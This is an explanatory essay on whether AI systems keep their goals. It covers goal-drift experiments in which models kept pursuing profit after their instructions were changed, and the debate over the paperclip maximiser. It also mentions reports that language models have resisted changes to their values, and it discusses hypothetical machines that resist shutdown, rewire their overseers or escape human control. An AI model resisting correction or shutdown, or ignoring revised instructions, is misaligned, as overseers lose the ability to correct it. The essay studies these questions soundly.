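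Size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with models trained to imitate an optimiser step by step, variance came to dominate the errors as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

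A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Invented numbers show why this matters:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Larger model | 5 | 10 | 15 | 67% |

The larger model is more accurate and less erratic, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. A second post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

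The results are also compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A chess player who wants to win every game may lose each one in a different way, and a faulty weighing scale may always read two kilos too high without having any goal. Hägele and colleagues measured bias against answers or standards they had chosen, so their experiments couldn't show whether a model was aiming at something else. The experiments are better evidence about how reliably models carry out long tasks than about what goals the models have.

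### Goal drift during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether language models keep to an assigned goal. Each model managed investments in a simulated trading firm, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to change.

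The researchers measured drift as the fall, under pressure, in the share of its budget that a model invested as instructed. A model that invested 80 per cent as instructed without pressure and 60 per cent with it had a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Firmly telling the models to ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift.

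In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, although it sometimes failed to sell a few it no longer needed. The models were generally worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

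An instrumental goal might have become a final one here, as in the keys game, or the models might have been repeating themselves. The researchers tested this by replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so the length of the task wasn't the main problem. When the researchers instead filled the earlier rounds with nonsense replies attributed to the model, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the models were copying a pattern, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

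In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 rounds of pressure. But many drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. Some invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

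In another test, the researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to say the goal was low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched.

Menon and colleagues count it as drift when a model carries on as before after its instructions change, because it is not following the new ones. Someone interested in goal preservation might count the same behaviour as success, because the model kept the goal it already had. The behaviour could also be a habit of making the same trades. The test measures how well a model follows its current instructions, so a model could pass it perfectly without having profits or emissions as a goal.

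### What would reveal a final goal?

Whether these systems have goals depends partly on what we mean by "goal". In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) counts a system as having a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. By this definition, the agent that collects keys has a goal. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a system to represent possible outcomes, predict which plans would lead to them, and consistently use these predictions to choose plans that lead to the outcomes it favours. They consider it an open question how far trained systems do this.

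Even a system that meets the stricter definition may pursue an outcome only as a means to something else. Researchers can test for this by making the outcome useless for the suspected purpose, as Langosco and colleagues did when they supplied more keys than the agent could use. But each test rules out only the purposes researchers have thought of, and a language model could have many. A model's stated preferences may also not match its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues, who relied mainly on stated preferences, found that GPT-4o implicitly valued lives in some countries above lives in others, though it might deny this if asked directly.

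The drift experiments test only goals that researchers wrote into a model's instructions, not goals that the model acquired in training. Arike and colleagues note that language models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to, which suggests that they may have goals of their own.

None of these experiments followed one model's final goal as the model became more intelligent. Mazeika and colleagues compared smaller models with separate, larger ones. If the larger models have more coherent preferences, that is some evidence of what training tends to produce at each size, but not of whether any one model would keep its goal as it became more capable.

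## Does the paperclip maximiser assume what it sets out to show?

Anyone who tells the paperclip story decides in advance what the machine's goal is, how capable it becomes and how long it keeps that goal. Critics object that the story therefore assumes its conclusion. Writers have used the story to make several different points, and whether the objection is fair depends on which point is being made.

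### Where the story came from

In March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology, about a machine devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He argued that such a machine seems stupid to us only because we judge it with all our moral instincts. Bostrom's paper came out the same year, and accounts differ on who thought of the example first.

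Bostrom uses the machine twice in that paper. He first includes it in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from people, next to a machine whose only goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to rebel. He writes that a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal "seems perfectly possible" and offers no further argument there. Three sections later, he uses the machine again as an example of what could happen if programmers make a mistake.

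In *Superintelligence*, the machine manages a factory, and its designers deliberately give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Many readers concluded that the danger lies in asking a machine for something foolish. In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that this lesson was a misunderstanding and "false and not valuable". In the version Yudkowsky intended, described earlier, nobody asks the machine for paperclips.

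| Version | How the machine gets its goal | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's list (2003) | No explanation | A very intelligent machine could want almost anything |
| Bostrom's later passage (2003) | Programmers make a mistake | Good intentions are not enough |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Designers ask for paperclips | A harmless-looking goal can be deadly without limits |
| Yudkowsky's complaint (2022) | It emerges by accident | Designers may not control what a machine comes to want |

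A storyteller can assume the machine's goal in the first version, but not in the last, where the whole point is to show how the machine got that goal.

### The argument in eight steps

Written out in full, the story contains assumptions, arguments and predictions:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. People build a machine far more capable than themselves. | Empirical |
| 2. Its only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. | Stipulated |
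| 3. A mind can combine great intelligence with this goal. | Argued for |
| 4. The machine keeps the goal as it becomes more capable. | Argued for |
| 5. It could make more paperclips with more matter and energy, including what people need to live. | Argued for |
| 6. It does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. | Stipulated, by calling it a maximiser |
| 7. Nobody can stop it. | Empirical |
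| 8. It turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories. | Follows from the other steps |

The charge of circularity is mostly about the claim that the machine keeps its goal. Bostrom first describes the machine as resisting any change to its goal, and doesn't argue for this until two sections later. He limits that argument to a machine with "a clearly identified top goal" and adds that it need not apply to people, who may not have a top goal.

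### Does the goal last by definition?

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig calls the usual case for lasting goals the "finality argument". It starts from the idea that a rational agent must have a well-defined final goal, because otherwise it would either do nothing or act arbitrarily. Totschnig then gives two versions of the argument:

- **From consequences:** Changing a final goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never change it. This is the five-step argument in brief.
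- **From rank:** By definition, no goal ranks higher than a final one, so nothing could justify changing it.

The argument from rank relies openly on a definition, but it also contains a mistake, because a final goal can justify its own replacement. In the promise to Alice, the machine rewrites its goal because doing so yields 70 extra paperclips instead of none. The change serves the paperclip goal, so no higher goal is needed to justify it.

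The same example shows that the argument from consequences isn't circular. If its conclusion were true by definition, it would have no exceptions, but it is false whenever changing a goal is the best way to achieve the original one. Totschnig's "never" is therefore too strong, but Bostrom wrote only that deliberately changing one's top goal would "generally" be irrational.

The argument becomes circular if "rational agent" means an agent that maximises a *fixed* utility function, because "a rational agent keeps its goal" then means only that an agent with a fixed goal has a fixed goal. In online debates about terminal goals, some people argue that changing its final goal makes an agent irrational, and they appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. But the theorem's conditions concern an agent's preferences at a single time. One condition is that an agent that prefers paperclips to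 staples and staples to thumbtacks must also prefer paperclips to thumbtacks. An agent could meet all the conditions on Monday with paperclips at the top of its list, and again on Tuesday with thumbtacks at the top.

An agent can lose money by changing its goals. Suppose it pays a dollar on Monday to swap its thumbtacks for paperclips, then pays another dollar on Tuesday to swap them back. It ends up with the thumbtacks it started with and two dollars less. An agent that cares about the loss has a reason to avoid such changes, but they could still happen.

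An opponent can also choose a convenient definition of rationality. One proposal is that an agent that doesn't know what is worth wanting should choose whatever leaves it most free to change its mind. By that standard, a paperclip maximiser is irrational. We can't learn from either definition which machines people will build or what those machines will do.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives several reasons why a real machine might not be a pure maximiser. The machine may have too little time to find the best action and settle for one that is good enough. It may prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself, so the machine must work with an imperfect one and might change its goal by accident.

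Suppose a machine accepts the first plan it finds that will produce at least 80 paperclips. Rewriting its goal would produce 85, and keeping it would produce 100. If the machine considers the rewrite first, it will rewrite its goal, even though it foresees the result and judges it by its present goal. A maximiser would keep looking and find the better plan, which is to keep its goal. The conclusion that the maximiser's goal will last therefore rests partly on the assumption that it always chooses the best plan.

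Häggström acknowledges that it is somewhat circular to argue that a machine that gave up paperclips for a worthier aim was never a paperclip maximiser. The argument assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of that kind, which is part of the theory he was defending.

A storyteller can avoid the problem by being careful about what to stipulate. There is a difference between these two descriptions:

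- The machine wants as many paperclips as possible.
- The machine wants as many paperclips as possible, and nothing it could learn would change this.

The paperclip maximiser story assumes its conclusion if the storyteller stipulates that nothing could change the machine's mind. The story can then illustrate a lasting goal, but it can't give us any reason to expect one. If the storyteller stipulates only that the machine wants paperclips, the claim that it will keep wanting them needs an argument and could turn out to be false.

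### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon make a different charge. They reduce the argument that AI threatens humanity to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A superintelligence has *general* intelligence, which includes every important mental ability that people have. But the claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

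Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. It seems arbitrary to assume that the machine would have only the thoughts that help it win.

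They list four things that a defender of the argument might say about such a machine, and Häggström responds to each:

| What a defender might say | Häggström's response |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goal. | False, because a superintelligence can do anything people can |
| It can reflect on its goal but won't. | Uncertain, and may depend on its design |
| It will reflect on its goal but never revise it. | Mostly true, apart from special situations in game theory |
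| It will revise its goal but not act on the new one. | Impossible, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

Häggström's main example is a paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by its current one, comparing how many paperclips each would lead to, so it usually keeps the goal it has. The machine may understand ecosystems better than any biologist, and it has thought about its goal as Müller and Cannon say it should, but it has used all this intelligence to maximise paperclips. Häggström concludes that we can treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

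Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent mind can still consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to believe it. Likewise, a superintelligent machine can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, and the machine would still win just as many, it would reject the claim as false.

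This works for a technical term like "utility", but less well for ordinary moral language. People who say that keeping a promise is "better" don't mean that it wins more games of Go, and the machine would know that. Häggström has a stronger reply that doesn't depend on what the words mean. The machine could accept that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering, and still not see why that matters, since all it wants is to win at Go. Häggström allows that this reply would fail if some moral truths would move any sufficiently intelligent mind, but doubts that such truths exist.

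The charge of equivocation fails, because we can state the argument using only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving goals. A machine with enough of this skill could escape human control, and almost any goal could be combined with that skill. The argument doesn't require the machine to be ignorant of anything, and the machine would probably need to understand ethics, if only to predict what people will do.

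Müller and Cannon are still right that the definition of intelligence doesn't settle how a machine will reflect. If we define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, we leave good judgement about goals out of the definition, but we don't show that machines with the skill will lack the judgement.

### Would a clever machine notice the mistake?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that stories like the paperclip maximiser contradict themselves. In the title's example, people program a machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The machine has to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet also believe that being kind to people could mean doing something to them violently against their will. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

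Bill Hibbard made a similar objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learns to value smiling faces from pictures and then fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied that this machine would be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that critics imagine a "ghost in the machine", an agent that reads its own code and can decide to do something more sensible. There is no such agent, because the code itself makes the decisions. Programmers could add code that checks the machine's goal against what they meant. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but warned that it could go wrong. For example, if the machine had to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, it might rewire their brains to make them satisfied.

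Loosemore finds this odd, since a machine that has to check with its programmers before it acts should check before rewiring them. The two sides seem to have different designs in mind. If the programmers' approval is a score to maximise, rewiring them is an effective way to raise it. If their approval is a condition that every action must meet, the machine must get it before rewiring them.

Loosemore also objects, more broadly, that these stories rely on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", in which the machine reaches a conclusion and then refuses to consider that its reasoning might be wrong. But a superintelligence would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its calculations short. According to Loosemore, the story makes sense only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its engineers tell it that the dopamine plan results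 from a design error.

That is the reply a paperclip maximiser would give, but only to one kind of complaint:

| What the engineers say | What a paperclip maximiser does |
|---|---|
| "You have miscalculated how much wire you need." | It checks, because a mistake could cost it paperclips |
| "Your reasoning is sometimes unreliable." | It adds safeguards, for the same reason |
| "We never meant you to want this." | It agrees and carries on |

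The paperclip maximiser can doubt any of its beliefs. But like Bostrom's machine that makes people smile, it can know what its designers meant without having that as its goal.

Loosemore expects the machine to notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a safer kind of mind. But learning that its reasoning is unreliable gives the machine a reason to reason more carefully, not to change its goal, because it would judge any redesign by how many paperclips it expected the new design to produce.

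Loosemore's objection is stronger when the machine's goal is to carry out its designers' intentions, because the engineers' complaint is then evidence that it is failing by its own standard. Something similar may happen when a machine has to work out what an instruction in ordinary language means. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This was only a conversation about an imaginary case, but GPT-4o interpreted the instruction less literally than the machines in these stories do.

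Loosemore also thinks the stories depend on an outdated picture of AI, in which a machine reasons with explicit logical statements and one of them states its goal. In what Loosemore calls a "swarm relaxation intelligence", many simple elements adjust to one another to satisfy a large number of weak constraints at once, so no single statement determines the system's goal. In 2014, Loosemore counted the world's roughly seven billion people as swarm systems, and found no logical system that worked at anything near human level.

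Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to the logical picture. This is a good reason to doubt that developers will build exactly the machine in the story, but it doesn't make the story contradictory. A network can still learn a goal that nobody intended, as the key-collecting agent did.

### What can one example prove?

A single example is enough to prove that something is possible, so if the aim is to show that a very intelligent machine could want only paperclips, the storyteller can choose that goal. But describing a machine doesn't show that it could exist. For example, we can describe a machine that finds the largest prime number, even though it couldn't exist because there is no largest prime.

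Armstrong therefore argues for the possibility directly. For a machine with a written utility function, he considers it trivially true, since a programmer could replace the function with any other. He then looks for ways to build machines that lack such a function but still pursue a chosen goal:

- **An ideal designer:** AIXI is a mathematical model of a learning agent that pursues whatever reward it is given about as well as any agent could. No real computer could run it. But if we imagine giving it a reward for paperclips, it could design the best paperclip-making machine that could exist in our world.
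- **A threat:** One part of a system is intelligent and wants above all to survive. A simpler part counts paperclips and deletes the intelligent part if there are too few. The whole system then works to make paperclips.
- **An oracle:** An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A less intelligent machine that wants paperclips can ask it what each plan would lead to and choose the best one.

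The oracle also shows how a goal could survive an increase in intelligence. The machine that consults it could be a very simple program that picks the plan predicted to produce the most paperclips. If engineers then install a better oracle, the whole system becomes more capable, but the program still chooses in the same way, even if the new oracle can answer every question about ethics. The argument doesn't need to assume that the goal will last, because the upgrade doesn't change the program, which contains the goal.

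A critic could reply that an oracle that capable must have goals of its own. Armstrong answers that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, so the critic would have to explain why this ability can be used for some goals but not others.

Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could have a given goal must also accept some surprising claims. For example, Armstrong points out that they would have to believe a human society could not build a superintelligence with that goal even if it had a million years, enormous resources and every reason to succeed.

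These arguments support the possibility of a paperclip maximiser much better than the story does. But Armstrong says they don't prove what people could build. For AI designers, he says, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so designers have to work on the goals separately.

### From an example to a forecast

A forecaster can't choose the machine's goal. To predict that something like a paperclip maximiser will threaten people, we need evidence that developers will build machines with such goals and that those goals will last.

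Häggström, crediting Armstrong, suggests picturing a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. At one extreme, a path could end at almost any goal. At the other, every path leads to the same goal, perhaps the morally correct one. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of end points. Designers then wouldn't have to specify a perfect goal, only one from which the machine would move towards an acceptable end point. Anyone who stipulates a lasting paperclip goal assumes that it is an end point.

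A forecaster also needs to know what machines with less extreme goals would do. Bostrom's 2012 paper says that some things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad argues that this runs together claims that need separate support:

| Thorstad's name | The claim, applied to resources |
|---|---|
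| Goal Realization | Resources would help to achieve a wide range of goals. |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue resources. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. |

Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An agent with several goals may reject an action that would help with one goal because it would damage another.

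The paperclip maximiser is given only one goal, so it sacrifices nothing else it values by taking everything. It will therefore do whatever would help it make more paperclips. A single goal is a legitimate assumption in an example, but we can't infer from it how agents with several goals will behave.

Having several goals isn't always enough to make a machine safe. Suppose a machine wants paperclips but considers each serious crime as bad as losing a million of them. It wouldn't steal a load of wire that would make 500,000. But all the iron in the Earth would make about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, so the machine would commit many crimes to get that iron. Thorstad calls this kind of problem "rapid swamping". A machine could avoid it if extra paperclips mattered less and less to it, or if it refused to commit certain crimes no matter how many paperclips it would gain.

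Some researchers have tried to forecast the danger from machines by considering how many possible goals would make one dangerous. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain mathematical sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. In a simplified version, a machine can either shut down or choose one of nine other outcomes. If we assign ten different scores to these outcomes at random, shutting down gets the highest score one time in ten. In the other nine cases, the machine has a reason to resist shutdown.

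Thorstad replies that designers could make harmless behaviour win in the same way. Suppose they replace shutdown with a sleep mode that has 90 internal states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. There are now 99 possible outcomes, and the best one is in sleep mode about 91 per cent of the time. We might object that a sensible machine would value these states about equally, but then we can no longer predict what the machine will do by counting outcomes.

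Counting possible goals also doesn't account for how an agent gets them. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to want to harm her. A machine's goals likewise depend on how it learns and what its training rewards, so we can't treat every possible goal as equally likely.

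Developers' choices also affect how long a goal will last. In 2003, Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal, because the argument for lasting goals would then apply to it. Developers of today's leading models have relied on training instead, so a forecaster can't learn a model's goals from its design and has to find out what goals training produces.
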